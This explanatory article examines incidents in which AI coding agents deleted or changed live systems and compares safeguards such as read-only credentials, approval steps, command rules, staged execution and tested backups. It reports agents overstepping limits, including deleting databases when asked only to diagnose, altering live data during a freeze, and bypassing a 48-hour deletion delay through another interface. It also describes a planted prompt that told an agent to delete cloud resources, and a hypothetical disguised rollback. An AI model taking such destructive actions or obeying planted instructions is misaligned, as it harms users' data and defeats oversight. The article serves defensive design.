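Amazon blames its December 2025 outage on a role with the wrong permissions, but the cause is still in dispute. The Standard repeats the Financial Times' claim that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, decided to delete and recreate an environment, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Amazon called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved, so it accepts that they were. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted anything.

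By contrast, a 2025 case involving Amazon Q, another coding tool, was an attack. Someone exploited a token with the wrong permissions to plant a prompt in the tool's code editor extension. The prompt contained instructions for the agent to delete cloud resources.

| Case | Model's error | Error by people or suppliers | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Changed live data during a freeze | Left the agent able to change live data | None reported |
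| PocketOS | Deleted a live volume to fix a test problem | Token with full access, immediate deletion | None reported |
| Opus 5 case | Confused live with test | Gave the agent unlimited rights | None reported |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Reported but unconfirmed | Role with the wrong permissions | None reported |
| Amazon Q extension | None needed | Token with the wrong permissions | Planted prompt |

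In all five cases, an agent or a token had more access than the task required. A company can truthfully call this user error, but in at least three cases the extra access did no harm until a model also made a mistake. Reducing the access would have helped no matter who was more to blame.

### Which safeguard stops which error

| Safeguard | Wrong diagnosis | Planted command | Live system mistaken for test | What it can miss |
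|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Agent can't act on it | Agent can't run it | Agent can't change it | Leaked secrets, bad advice to a person |
| Approval of changes | Stopped if the engineer checks the cause | Stopped if she spots it | Stopped if the request shows the real target | Repairs that look ordinary |
| Rules on commands | Rarely stopped | Stopped if the type of command is forbidden | Stopped if a rule protects the live system | Permitted commands used wrongly |
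| Staged execution | Stopped if harm appears early | Same | Damage may be limited | Slow faults, leaks |
| Tested backups | Data restored afterwards | Same | Same | The outage itself, leaks |

*Read-only access* is the strongest of these, but it has to come from the agent's credentials, not its instructions. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway user johanstivenrengifo reports asking the company's agent only to analyse a connection error, and says it deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty replacement. This account is also unconfirmed. The team also needs to remove any other credentials the agent could find, like the token in the PocketOS case. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project and environment, and one for only the test environment should have made the PocketOS deletion fail.

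*Rules on commands* can stop an attack even if nobody notices it. Shah proposes letting the agent read freely, requiring approval for ordinary changes, and blocking shell commands and changes to access rights. He expects this to stop most of the attacks in his test but didn't measure it. The system that receives the commands must enforce the rules. The PocketOS agent avoided the website's 48-hour delay by using another interface, and a rule written only in its prompt would not have stopped it.

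*Staged execution* means making a change in small steps and checking the result after each one. The shop's agent could apply a repair to one of the three copies of the payment service and wait. This would quickly expose a version that refuses every card, but it wouldn't expose a restart that only postpones the memory problem by six hours. Delaying a deletion also gives people time to catch a mistake. Railway now waits 48 hours before it carries out any deletion, and also delays the deletion of backups. A team whose little-used database is scheduled for deletion on Friday evening still has to notice by Sunday evening.

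The agent must also not have permission to move a change from one stage to the next. Railway says its agent holds destructive changes for the user to review. In the complaint by murphycrews, the agent prepared, applied and deployed its changes in one sequence.

*Backups* limit the loss after everything else has failed. Suppose the shop copies its order database every night at 02:00, and an agent deletes the database at 15:10. The newest copy is 13 hours and 10 minutes old, so at 40 orders an hour, the shop loses about 530 orders even if the restoration works perfectly, which it may not. The Swedish edition of the TV show *The Challenge* lost a finished season, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the backup system had failed too. A newspaper's sources say an AI agent deleted the season, but the broadcaster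 blames human error. A restoration drill would have helped in either case. The team should regularly use credentials that the agent can't reach to restore a copy to a separate system and check that recent orders are there.

### Approving a fix that looks ordinary

Among generative systems in the registry that acted themselves, real harm appears in 8% of the records for tools that needed approval and 54% of those for fully autonomous tools. Kumar and colleagues don't treat this gap as an effect of autonomy, because the records for tools that needed approval are almost all researchers' reports and demonstrations, which rarely involve real harm under any conditions.

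Approval works best when a command is obviously strange. In the PocketOS case, the agent might honestly have asked, "Delete the unused test volume to fix the credential problem?", which looks like routine maintenance. The volume's identifier is a string of letters and numbers, and the engineer would have had to look it up to learn that the live system used that volume. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that users can't reliably recognise what an agent's actions will do to their files.

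Planted repairs can look just as routine. Suppose a delivery note leads the shop's agent to propose, "Return the database to version 8.3, as repair procedure 114 recommends." This resembles an ordinary rollback, so a rule that blocks dangerous commands would probably let it through. The procedure number makes the proposal look official, and automation bias makes the engineer less likely to look up the procedure. A survey by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, suggests that people who distrust AI output don't always check it. TechTarget reports that 96% of the 1,100 developers surveyed did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

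Ordinary code can write a more useful request from the company's own records:

```
Change       Database db-2, from version 8.4.2 to 8.3
Affects      Live orders and payments
To undo      Reinstall 8.4.2, about 20 minutes
Security     Version 8.3 has a known flaw
Evidence     One log entry, containing text from a customer
Procedure    No procedure 114 on file
```

None of these lines depends on the agent's description of its own plan. The last three give the engineer good reasons to refuse, and she can read them in a few seconds. If the agent had instead drawn a wrong conclusion from genuine records and proposed a version with no known flaw, the request would look much less suspicious, and she would have to check the diagnosis itself.
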